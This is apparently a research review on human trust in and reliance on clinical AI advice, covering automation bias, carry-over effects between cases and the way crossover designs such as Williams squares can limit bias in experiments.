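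In a trivia experiment with a language model, people's trust dropped immediately after the model made an error (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2025). They soon rated its individual answers as reliable again, but their overall trust took much longer to return, and some described lasting distrust.

When researchers ask about trust can also affect the result. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, had people operate a robot whose reliability sometimes dropped. Ratings during the run showed a loss of trust after early drops, which a rating at the end would have missed. But an error near the end is still fresh in people's minds when they fill in the final questionnaire. This may explain a contrary result in a student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance, where people rated an AI as more trustworthy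 when its error had come early, though the weight they gave its advice didn't differ significantly.

### Systems that get better or worse

A hospital may introduce an AI system that works poorly at first and improves after an update. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, studied a simple version of this. Over 300 trials, participants decided which of two colours was more common in a picture, with advice from an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for another. Trust declined in both groups. In a second experiment, where accuracy rose from 70% to 100%, trust increased.

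Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain after people use a poor system. Another explanation is that people expected a fairly good aid and judged it by its whole record. An aid that improves steadily from 50% to 100% accuracy is right 75% of the time overall, while one that improves steadily from 70% to 100% is right 85% of the time. Someone who expected about 80% would be disappointed by the first aid and pleased with the second. On either explanation, the poor start still affects trust after the aid has improved.

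Two members of the same team repeated the first experiment with a direct measure of behaviour. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 online workers chose a colour before they saw the advice, so the researchers could count how often they changed their answer to match the aid's. This time, trust stayed level in both groups, but people switched to the aid's answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it deteriorated. The two trends clearly differed from each other, although neither was significant alone.

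Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. But their measure of reliance can rise or fall even if people keep treating the advice the same way. Suppose a person judges 70% of the pictures correctly and is less sure when wrong, so that when they disagree with the aid, they switch 60% of the time if their own answer is wrong and 30% of the time if it is right. With a perfect aid, the person is wrong in every disagreement, so they switch in 60% of disagreements. With an aid that is right half the time, the person is right in most disagreements, so they switch in only 39%. The changes in the experiment, about 10 points up in one group and 15 points down in the other, were smaller than this 21-point difference.

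The same problem could affect studies of doctors. If doctors reject more advice after an unsafe case, the reason may be that the later advice conflicted more often with things they were sure about. Comparing groups on the same patient, with the same advice, avoids this problem.

### Would clinicians react in the same way?

None of the experiments that varied the number or timing of errors shows how doctors respond after an AI recommends an unsafe dose. Their participants judged diagrams, insects, legal cases, trivia and colours, where a mistake could not harm a patient. A doctor has good reason to check the next dose more carefully even if another error is unlikely, because it could be fatal. One unsafe recommendation might therefore change a clinician's behaviour more than a wrong trivia answer would change a participant's.

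Clinicians also face a different choice from the participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Anthis and colleagues, who chose whether to use an algorithm at all. The hospital usually makes that choice, and doctors decide what to do with each recommendation. They can reject one recommended dose without giving up the system, so they have less need to stop using it after an error. The nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues still accepted most of the correct advice, although the AI was wrong about half the time.

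The entomology experiment is probably the most useful guide to how timing affects professionals, and it suggests that the timing of an error matters when people can recognise it for themselves. Advice to give the first patient an obviously dangerous dose might therefore do lasting damage to a doctor's trust, while the timing of a misread heart sound would hardly matter if the doctor missed the error.

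Trust may recover more slowly in hospitals because clinicians rarely get the feedback that would reveal an improvement in the system. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that better performance can restore trust only if people can detect it, and that even then trust often stays below its original level. After a serious error, a clinician may start to double-check the system or ignore it. A clinician who ignores it has much less chance of learning that its advice is sound again than one who double-checks it.

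If reliance recovers within a few cases, as it did for Kahr and colleagues' participants, researchers should look for an error's effect in the case right after it, because an average over all later cases could easily miss it. In a six-patient session like the one at Imperial, the change might appear in only one or two of each doctor's decisions.

### Repeating the AI's errors without the AI

When people have followed an AI system's errors, the system can also influence their later decisions, even after it is gone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this in three experiments, one with psychology students and two with online participants. None recruited clinicians.

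The participants looked at pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. The AI gave correct advice about almost every kind of sample, but it was always wrong about samples that were 40% dark and 60% light. People could see the difference fairly easily, and those who worked without the AI made few mistakes on these samples.

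In the second experiment, one group classified 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 more alone, while the other group worked alone throughout. In the third, everyone classified 40 samples with advice and 40 without, but in different orders. These are the average error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2, AI then alone | 35% | 18% |
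| 2, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3, AI then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3, alone then AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its particular error after the AI was removed. They made almost no mistakes on other kinds of sample. The effect also spread to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified 2.9 of the 5 new samples in line with its error, compared with 2.2 for people who had not.

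Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had been relying on the advice may have been slow to start examining the samples carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The results with the new samples fit the second explanation better, since carelessness alone would not push people's guesses towards the AI's error. Participants had learned and practised the correct rule beforehand, so they had good grounds to reject the AI's labels for the samples that were 40% dark. The rule gave no answer for the evenly mixed samples, so it was more reasonable to let the AI guide them there.

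Noticing the AI's errors didn't reliably protect people from making them. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in its advice. There was also no clear relationship between how accurate participants thought the AI was and how many of its errors they made, so people can apparently trust a system less and still make its mistakes. In the earlier experiments, perceived accuracy and errors had gone together.

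Error rates varied widely between people. In the second phase of the third experiment, the group that had started with the AI made errors on 33% of the relevant samples on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Some people must therefore have repeated the error most of the time, while many others rarely did.

Vicente and Matute had also hoped that people who did the task alone first would be better at resisting the AI, but these people's error rate rose from 7% to 37% when the advice appeared. Still, forty easy samples protect people much less than years of medical practice, and an experienced doctor is unlikely to change a firm rule because of a few dozen wrong labels. A trainee who is still learning where to draw the line between normal and abnormal heart sounds seems more vulnerable.

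The third experiment also shows that a person's unaided answers can be a misleading baseline if that person has already used the AI. The AI appeared to raise the error rate by 30 percentage points among people who worked alone first, but by only 4 among those who used the AI first, because the latter group were still making its errors when they worked alone.

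## How can the order of cases limit carry-over, and what does it leave in place?

Researchers can choose when a doctor sees a dangerous recommendation and which cases follow it, but they can't make the doctor forget it. Medical statisticians face a similar choice in crossover trials, where each patient takes two or more treatments in turn and an early treatment may affect the response to a later one. Their methods also help with AI advice, although a doctor may remember a bad recommendation long after a drug would have left a patient's body.

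### A model of one answer

A common model treats each answer as a sum of five parts:

Response = participant + position + current condition + carry-over from the previous condition + error

Each part can be read as percentage points added to the chance that a doctor stops an AI's recommendation. A cautious doctor stops more recommendations of every kind (participant). Doctors get quicker or more tired as the session goes on (position). They stop unsafe advice more often than safe advice (current condition), which is usually the effect researchers want to measure. Unsafe advice in one case may make them more likely to stop the next recommendation, whether safe or unsafe (carry-over). The error covers everything else, including differences between patients unless the researchers add a term for them.

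The model assumes that only the previous case affects the current one. *15.3 - Definitions with a Crossover Design*, from Penn State's online statistics course, justifies this by saying that if the previous treatment has little carry-over effect, earlier ones usually have little too, and that designs able to separate their effects are impractical. The assumption is less safe for trust, because a doctor who has lost faith in an AI system may stay wary for the rest of the session.

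The model also assumes that carry-over is the same whatever case comes next. Penn State's *15.5 - Higher-order Carryover Effects* calls carry-over that depends on the current condition "complex carryover", and doctors' reactions to AI advice probably carry over in this way. At Imperial, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, so extra caution could raise the stopping rate by at most 17 percentage points for unsafe advice but by up to 71 for safe advice.

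### Two cases in two orders

In the simplest counterbalanced experiment, half of the doctors see condition A and then condition B, and the other half see B and then A. Write "position" for the change between the first case and the second that would happen anyway. Each group's average difference between A and B is then:

Order AB: A − B = true difference − position − carry-over from A

Order BA: A − B = true difference + position + carry-over from B

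When researchers average the two groups, the position effect cancels:

Estimated difference = true difference + ½ × (carry-over from B − carry-over from A)

In an invented example, A is unsafe advice and B is safe advice. In the first case, doctors stop 80% of unsafe recommendations and 30% of safe ones. In the second case, these rates fall by 4 percentage points because doctors are tired, and rise by 12 points if the first case's advice was unsafe. Safe advice has no carry-over.

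| Order | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, then safe | 80% | 38% | 42 points |
| Safe, then unsafe | 76% | 30% | 46 points |
| Average | 78% | 34% | 44 points |

The true difference is 50 points, so carry-over has reduced the measured difference by 6 points, half of the 12-point carry-over. If safe advice also raised doctors' stopping rate in the next case by 12 points, the measured difference would be exactly 50 points. But the two average rates would be 84% and 34%, each 6 points higher than without carry-over.

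Counterbalancing cancels carry-over only when it is equal in both orders. Penn State's *15.2 - Disadvantages* makes the same point about drug trials, where an active drug given first may still affect patients in the second period, while a placebo would not. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove the point under fairly weak assumptions, which allow people to react to the earlier condition in very different ways as long as the average carry-over is the same in both orders.

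Safe and unsafe AI advice are unlikely to carry over equally, because unsafe advice gives a doctor reason to trust the system less and safe advice gives reason to trust it more. If safe advice in the example lowered the rate on the next case by 4 points, the estimated difference would fall to 42 points.

This kind of error makes doctors look worse than they are at telling safe advice from unsafe. Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, show that when carry-over shrinks the estimate in this way, researchers are more likely to miss a real effect but no more likely to claim one that doesn't exist.

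### What each arrangement removes

Researchers with more than two cases have several ways to arrange them.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What it costs or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Same order for everyone | Differences in history between doctors | Condition, position and carry-over are mixed together |
| Random order for each doctor | Position effects, on average | Chance imbalances, and unequal carry-over |
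| Safe case first | Any effect of unsafe advice on the first case | Safe cases come earlier on average, and the start may build trust |
| Latin square | Position effects, exactly | One condition may nearly always follow another |
| Williams square | Position effects, and uneven pairings of neighbouring conditions | Part of any unequal carry-over |
| Separate groups, one case each | All carry-over between cases | Many more doctors |
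| Washout period | Much of the memory of individual cases | A second visit, and what doctors have learned about the AI |

A fixed order can still be useful for comparing people, such as junior and senior doctors, because everyone reaches each case after seeing the same earlier ones. It is a poor way to compare conditions. In the heart-sound experiment, for example, the AI always performed worst at the end of the session.

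Random orders solve this problem on average, but they can be uneven in a small sample. If the Imperial researchers had placed their two unsafe cases at random among all six positions, the number of doctors starting with an unsafe case could easily have been as low as 7 or as high as 18.

A Latin square removes this unevenness for position. It is a set of orders in which each condition appears once in every order and once in every position. Suppose that researchers want to study four conditions:

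1. safe advice without an explanation
2. safe advice with an explanation
3. unsafe advice without an explanation
4. unsafe advice with an explanation

The simplest Latin square uses the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. Every condition appears once in each position, but condition 1 follows condition 4, which is unsafe, three times, while condition 2 follows only condition 1 and so never follows an unsafe case. If unsafe advice makes doctors stop 12 points more in the next case, the average for condition 1 rises by 9 points (three-quarters of 12) and the average for condition 2 doesn't change. Explanations would then seem to make doctors accept more safe advice, even if they had no effect.

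A Williams square avoids this by also balancing which condition comes before which.

| Group of doctors | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each condition follows each of the others exactly once. In the example, the averages for conditions 1 and 2 now rise by the same 6 points, so the false effect of explanations disappears.

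Some bias remains because no condition follows itself. Safe advice without an explanation comes after both kinds of unsafe advice, while unsafe advice without an explanation comes after only unsafe advice with one. The estimated difference between any two conditions is therefore off by a quarter of the difference between their carry-overs. That is 3 points here, compared with 9 points in the simpler square. In the AB/BA design, the error is half of the difference between the carry-overs.

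An even number of conditions needs one such square and an odd number needs two, according to R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs*, a manual page for statistical software. The software company SAS gives a square for six conditions whose first order is 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4. Each later order adds one to every number in the order before it, with 6 becoming 1. With six patients, six orders would be enough for each patient to follow every other equally often. The researchers would still have to decide which patients get unsafe advice, and there are 15 ways to choose two of the six.

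Researchers can keep carry-over from the previous case entirely out of the comparison by letting conditions follow themselves. Penn State calls a design strongly balanced when each condition follows every condition, including itself, equally often. With A for safe advice and B for unsafe advice, the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA together have this property. Each condition appears twice in every position, and each of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB occurs three times. Carry-over then raises or lowers the averages for A and B equally.

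But the design only works if carry-over lasts for one case. If the first unsafe case makes doctors warier by c points for the rest of the session, the design still understates the difference by c/8. It also requires an AI system that is dangerously wrong half the time, and half of the doctors would see a dangerous recommendation first. Researchers could begin with a safe practice case and exclude it from the analysis. Because A and B are equally common in the next position, any carry-over from the practice case would affect both equally.

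### Separate groups and washout periods

Separate groups protect most reliably against carry-over, provided that each doctor sees only one case, but they need more participants. Shi and Ye calculate that, without carry-over, a two-treatment crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups, where ρ is the correlation between one person's two answers. The crossover trial therefore needs half as many people if there is no correlation, and 28% as many with the correlation of 0.44 that Schultze and colleagues assumed for their advice experiments.

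This advantage can outweigh a lot of carry-over. By the same formulas, with equal numbers of people and a correlation of 0.44, carry-over would have to shrink the measured effect by about 47% before separate groups became more likely to detect it. However, the crossover trial would still underestimate the size of the effect.

Drug researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period. A Penn State lesson gives five times the drug's half-life (the time the body takes to remove half of it) as an example. According to the lesson, a washout does not help when the first treatment changes people permanently, as when they learn from an educational test. Learning that an AI system can be dangerous seems more like that kind of change than like a drug's effect, so a gap between cases may not remove it.

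Shi and Ye use the term "behavioral carry-over effect" for when an earlier treatment influences a later one through people's behaviour. Their example is a trial of a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill for preventing HIV in girls and young women. Someone used to the ring, which needs no daily effort, may find the pill more of a burden and take it less regularly. A gap between the two treatments would not necessarily remove this habit, and leaving people at risk without protection would have been unethical.

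Washout periods are common in radiology studies in which the same doctors read the same scans with and without AI. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes the usual precautions as a random order of images and often at least a month between two readings of the same case. The gap is meant to stop radiologists from remembering the scan, and it does little to make them forget their opinion of the AI.

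Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) followed this approach in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine radiologists looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, divided into two sets. In the first session, the radiologists read one set with AI and the other without. At least four weeks later, they read both sets again with the AI switched to the other set. Because each session included both kinds of reading, practice between sessions could not be mistaken for a benefit of the AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends avoiding this confusion between the effect of the software and the effect of the reading session.

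Within a session, though, nothing separated one AI reading from the next. Half of the 20 scans had at least one false alarm from the AI, and a radiologist who noticed one could become more suspicious of the AI on the following scans. The radiologists had also seen five correct AI findings before they started, partly to build their trust. The unaided readings in the second session came from people who had all used the AI already. That experience could affect the baseline, as Vicente and Matute's experiments on inherited errors suggest.

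Other research teams have used the same swap. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software for detecting visible clinically significant prostate cancer*, 16 readers each read 30 cases, half with AI and half without, and switched which half had AI after four weeks. The readers in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* made the switch after a month.

By contrast, the six radiologists in *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* all read the scans first without AI, and then with it two weeks later. They were faster with AI, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the scans a second time. The researchers reshuffled the scans but acknowledge that the radiologists may have recognised some of them.

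### The safe-first rule in a six-case session

After the safe opening case, there are ten ways to place the two unsafe Imperial cases in positions 2 to 6. We assume for now that the researchers used all ten equally often.

Suppose a doctor's first unsafe case makes them c percentage points more likely to stop each later recommendation, whether it is safe or unsafe. How many recommendations would this affect?

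- Each doctor's second unsafe case always comes after the first. That makes 38 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, or half.
- A safe case in positions 2 to 6 is equally likely to come before, between or after the two unsafe ones, so two-thirds of these cases follow an unsafe case. Since the opening case never does, that makes 76 of the 152 safe recommendations, also half.

Both rates therefore rise by c/2, and the difference between them is still correct. If c were 12 points, the published rates of 83% and 29% would each be 6 points too high as estimates for doctors who had not yet seen the AI make a dangerous mistake. Their rates would be 77% and 23%, which are also 54 points apart.

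Without the safe-first rule, two-thirds of safe recommendations would follow an unsafe one, because a safe case can come after either of two unsafe cases. The proportion for unsafe recommendations would still be half, because an unsafe case can come after only one other unsafe case. The safe rate would rise by 2c/3 and the unsafe rate by c/2, so the difference would be c/6 too small.

The cancellation is exact because the session happens to have two unsafe cases and four safe ones. Under the same assumptions, a session with three unsafe cases would need nine safe ones, and in general the number of safe cases must be the square of the number of unsafe cases.

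It also depends on the trial matrix, which Festor and colleagues published in an appendix. Checking this requires only the average position of each doctor's first unsafe case. If that average is 3, as it would be if all ten placements were used equally often, this kind of carry-over cancels exactly. If it is 2.5, the difference is c/8 too small. The researchers can't have used the placements exactly equally, because 38 doctors don't divide evenly by ten, but a small imbalance would hardly matter.

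Steady drift is a bigger problem for the safe-first rule. Suppose doctors become more cautious with every case, whatever advice they have seen, so their chance of stopping a recommendation rises by d points per case. Under this rule, unsafe cases have an average position of 4, but safe cases average only 3.25 because one of them always comes first. The estimated difference is therefore 0.75d too large. If doctors instead get tired and stop fewer recommendations as the session goes on, d is negative and the difference is too small.

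Researchers could remove the effect of drift by leaving the first case out of the analysis, because the remaining safe and unsafe cases both have an average position of 4. But two-thirds of the remaining safe cases follow an unsafe one, which brings back the error of c/6. The next table gives the error in the estimated difference for each choice and for other kinds of carry-over. A minus sign means the estimated difference is too small.

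| What changes the chance of stopping advice | Unsafe cases in any position | Safe case first | Safe case first but left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unsafe case adds c to all later cases | −c/6 | 0 | −c/6 |
| Every unsafe case adds c to all later cases | −c/2 | −c/4 | −c/2 |
| Every unsafe case adds c to the next case only | −c/6 | −c/10 | −c/5 |
| Each new position adds d | 0 | +0.75d | 0 |

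The safe-first rule reduces the error from all three kinds of carry-over but eliminates it for only one. The third row may be the most realistic if reliance recovers as quickly as it did in Kahr and colleagues' legal task. In that row, the error for c = 12 is about 1 point. These figures all assume that an unsafe case has the same effect on later safe and unsafe advice. If the first unsafe case added 20 points for later safe advice but only 5 for later unsafe advice, because doctors already stopped most unsafe advice, the safe-first difference would be 7.5 points too small.

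Drift alone could not have produced the main finding at Imperial, a gap of 54 points, because it would have to add 72 points with every case. Order matters more for small differences, such as the one between two kinds of explanation, and when the 83% or the 29% is used on its own. A hospital estimating how many dangerous doses doctors would let through needs the rate itself, which may be several points off even if the order of cases keeps drift from distorting the difference.

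The second case can be used to avoid some of these problems. Under the safe-first rule, every doctor has seen exactly one recommendation before it, and that recommendation was safe. On the second case, about 15 of the 38 doctors would see unsafe advice and about 23 would see safe advice. Comparing these two groups avoids both drift and carry-over from unsafe cases, and it measures how doctors respond to the first unsafe recommendation they see. The difference would have a standard error of about 14 points, which is precise enough to confirm a gap of 54 points but not to study a small one.

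### Testing for carry-over

Varying the order doesn't measure carry-over. Researchers have to look for it in the analysis, which Festor and colleagues don't report doing.

An old approach to two-case experiments is to test first whether the carry-overs differ. If the test finds no significant difference, the researchers analyze both cases. Otherwise they analyze only the first case, which no earlier case can have affected. Penn State explains that this procedure produces too many false positives, partly because the test for carry-over and the comparison of first cases are highly correlated.

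The test also misses a lot of carry-over. Liu and Zhang applied it to an experiment in which people rated their support for welfare spending on a three-point scale. With 453 people, a comparison of first answers alone would probably detect an effect of 0.20 points, but the carry-over test could detect only differences of 0.34 points or more. A study large enough for a trustworthy carry-over test would usually be large enough to rely on first answers alone, without a second case.

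A carry-over difference that the test often misses can still make the two-step procedure's confidence intervals unreliable. In Liu and Zhang's simulation of the procedure, which used figures from the same experiment, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92% of the time when the carry-overs were equal, but only 43% of the time when they differed by 0.19 points.

*Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* likewise advises researchers to rely largely on judgement when deciding whether a crossover design is suitable. Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers also report how large the carry-over difference would have to be to overturn their result. If the measured effect is t times its standard error, the carry-over difference would have to be 2 × (1 − 1.96/t) times the measured effect, or about 1.2 times when t is 5.

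In a review of eight political science papers, the estimated carry-over difference averaged about a third of the measured effect, well below what was needed to overturn the results. Reading a survey question probably changes people less than seeing an AI system recommend a dangerous dose, so doctors may show larger carry-over.

In longer sessions, researchers can add a lagged term to their statistical model to record whether the previous case was unsafe. Penn State mentions this as an alternative to a washout period. A second version could record whether any earlier case was unsafe, to allow for lasting wariness. The model also needs terms for position and for each doctor, because otherwise drift can look like carry-over. In the Imperial design, the average position is 4.75 for safe cases that follow an unsafe one, and 2.5 for safe cases in positions 2 to 6 that come before any unsafe case.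 A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore measure the carry-over plus 2.25 times the drift per position (c + 2.25d).

Comparing doctors at the same position avoids this but leaves few answers to compare. At the third case, about 23 of the 38 doctors would see safe advice, and about half of them would already have seen an unsafe case. At the fourth, about 19 of the doctors seeing safe advice would already have seen an unsafe case and 4 would not. By the fifth, every doctor who sees safe advice has already seen unsafe advice, so no comparison is possible. Together, the third and fourth cases would give an estimate of c with a standard error of about 15 points, and a test would miss even a rise of 30 points about half the time.

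Another test compares each doctor's first unsafe case with the second. It uses every doctor, but the second unsafe case comes two positions later on average, so the comparison measures c + 2d. It also has little power when most doctors stop unsafe advice both times. The Imperial doctors failed to stop about 13 unsafe recommendations. If 13 different doctors each missed one, the result would be statistically significant only if at least 11 of the misses came in the first unsafe case. The share of doctors stopping unsafe advice would then have to rise from 71% in the first unsafe case to 95% in the second.

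The researchers assigned the unsafe advice but did not control which doctors noticed the danger. Doctors who notice a dangerous dose may be more careful or more experienced than those who don't, and they might treat the next recommendation differently even if they had never seen the unsafe advice. Looking only at doctors who noticed, who are the ones with a reason to lose trust, could therefore confuse this difference with an effect of the advice.

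A researcher whose main interest is carry-over should show all the doctors safe advice for the first patient, then show half of them unsafe advice and half safe advice for the second. All of them would then see the same safe advice for the third patient. The researcher would need about 160 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 29% to 44% in the share who stop the third patient's advice. A study in a simulation suite could hardly recruit that many, but a large online study might.

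## How do order, error rate and briefing change the automation bias that a study measures?

Correct advice also affects later reliance, and some researchers deliberately start with several correct suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

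The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard label for how suspicious the image looks. The measure is how often they chose the correct category.

| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists got two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions right, and very experienced ones got five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when its suggested category was too high.

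The gap between the two columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and we can't separate them because every mammogram came with a suggestion. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have been right only 40% of the time, correct suggestions raised it by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20.

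The aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues included readings without AI, so its results are easier to interpret. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, but the pattern suggests that experience protects against being misled by false alarms.

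It may protect less against missed disease. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at those images less.

### Does a perfect start inflate the bias?

Ten correct suggestions in a row made the AI look more accurate to the radiologists than it would be in the second part of the experiment, where it was right 70% of the time. An AI with 70% accuracy would get its first ten cases right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). After seeing ten correct suggestions, a person who had no prior idea of the AI's accuracy and applied Laplace's rule of succession would expect it to be right in 11 of the next 12 cases. It would then be sensible to follow the AI in many doubtful cases, and the researchers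 would record the resulting mistakes as automation bias.

A hospital normally buys a system that has passed some validation, and its radiologists may use it for months before they meet a serious error. A system that is right 98% of the time has about an 82% chance of getting ten cases in a row right, so starting a study with ten correct cases is realistic for a good system. If anything, ten cases are too few to reproduce the trust that builds over a long record. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 paper, reports that people are least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when it has been generally reliable, they have several things to do at once and they are at the end of a shift. A study that didn't start with a run of correct advice would leave out the first of those conditions.

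The second argument is convincing for the first wrong suggestion after the start, which resembles the first failure of a trusted system. It is weaker for the average over all 12 wrong suggestions, because by the end the radiologists had been using an AI that was wrong about three times in ten. That is closer to a system that has broken down after a software update than to one in normal use. Both situations matter to a hospital, but a single average mixes them.

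Since everyone had the same perfect start, the experiment also can't show how much that start mattered. Some evidence suggests that the order of suggestions matters little. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment that varied the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. The order did not affect whether physicians accepted later suggestions. That would be unsurprising if the physicians, like the novices in the insect experiment, couldn't tell which suggestions were wrong.

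A direct test would give half the radiologists ten correct suggestions and the other half seven correct and three wrong, then show everyone the same wrong suggestion on the eleventh mammogram.

### Errors are much more common in the laboratory

The experiments that have come up most often here differ in nearly everything that could affect how closely people check advice.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Opening cases | Stated accuracy | Feedback on errors |
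|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 50 (24%) | Ten correct | No figure in abstract | None in abstract |
| Festor and colleagues, sepsis | 2 of 6 (33%) | One safe | No figure; validated on past data only | None described |
| Choudhury and colleagues, primary care | 11 of 21 (52%) | Four correct, then two wrong | No figure reported | After every case, with points |
| Kim and colleagues, pills | 18 of 100 (18%) | Fixed order | No figure reported | After every check |
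| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds | 20 of 40 (50%) | Nine of the first ten correct | 96% | None described |

The figure for sepsis counts only unsafe advice, but a hospital would still be unlikely to adopt an AI that was wrong this often. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 study of automation, cites earlier work suggesting that an aid may be worse than none when its reliability is below about 70% to 75%. The AIs for sepsis and primary care were below that range, as was the AI for heart sounds overall. The mammography AI was at the bottom of the range after the first ten cases, and only the pharmacists' aid was clearly above it.

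Researchers include so many errors partly to have enough of them to analyse. Kim and colleagues set their aid's accuracy at 82% so that pharmacists would find it useful but still see enough mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues collected 324 readings with wrong suggestions, 12 from each of 27 radiologists. If their AI had been wrong 2% of the time, they would have needed 16,200 readings, or 600 from each radiologist, to collect that many.

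A high error rate can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Participants who notice several mistakes may start checking everything. In a simple model, even a perfectly rational doctor would reject more advice from a system that is often dangerous.

Suppose a doctor stops any recommendation that looks dangerous enough. Unsafe advice usually looks more dangerous than safe advice, but not always, so the doctor has to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off stops more dangerous doses but also more sound ones. The best choice depends on how common unsafe advice is and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous dose than to stop a sound one. We can fit a standard model of such decisions, signal detection theory, to the Imperial results and then change only the share of unsafe advice.

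| Share of advice that is unsafe | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (as at Imperial) | 83% | 29% |
| 10% | 48% | 6% |
| 5% | 29% | 2% |
| 2% | 12% | 0.4% |

The doctor is equally good at recognising danger in every row. In the model, the apparent danger of the advice follows a normal curve, with the same spread for safe and unsafe advice. The model also treats the doctor's cut-off at Imperial as the best one for an AI that is unsafe a third of the time, which implies the doctor considers a missed danger 2.7 times as bad as a needless stop.

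These figures are not forecasts, because doctors rarely know a system's true error rate and probably adjust to it less than this imaginary doctor does. They might also consider a potentially fatal dose hundreds of times worse than a needless stop, and would then keep stopping most unsafe advice even if it were rare. But the model shows why a stopping rate from an experiment with many errors doesn't directly apply to a ward with few, and that a lower stopping rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

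### What happens when failures are rare?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and notes that researchers have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. People answer "no" more readily when few images contain what they are looking for. If the target is an AI's mistake, the same tendency would lead doctors to approve a larger share of bad advice as mistakes become rarer.

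In the paper's own experiments, people classify images of white blood cells and receive feedback on some images with known answers. The mix of those images can change how common the target seems, even if it stays just as rare in the other images. By the same reasoning, practice cases and feedback may teach participants in an advice experiment how often to expect the AI to be wrong.

Research on automation also suggests that people catch fewer errors when a system is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. Lyell and colleagues describe high accuracy as a known cause of more automation bias. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure.

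However, frequent errors don't reliably make people good at catching them. In the experiment that varied reliability, people detected fewer failures with even the least reliable automation than they did when working manually. Lyell and colleagues list exposure to automation failures among the remedies for automation bias that have had little success. Participants in the heart-sound study followed a great deal of wrong advice from an AI that was wrong half the time.

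Physicians who saw simple AI recommendations did better than if they had always followed them, in an experiment where most of the advice was poor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions each. Those who saw simple recommendations chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Another group, whose advice was less prescriptive, chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider the case.

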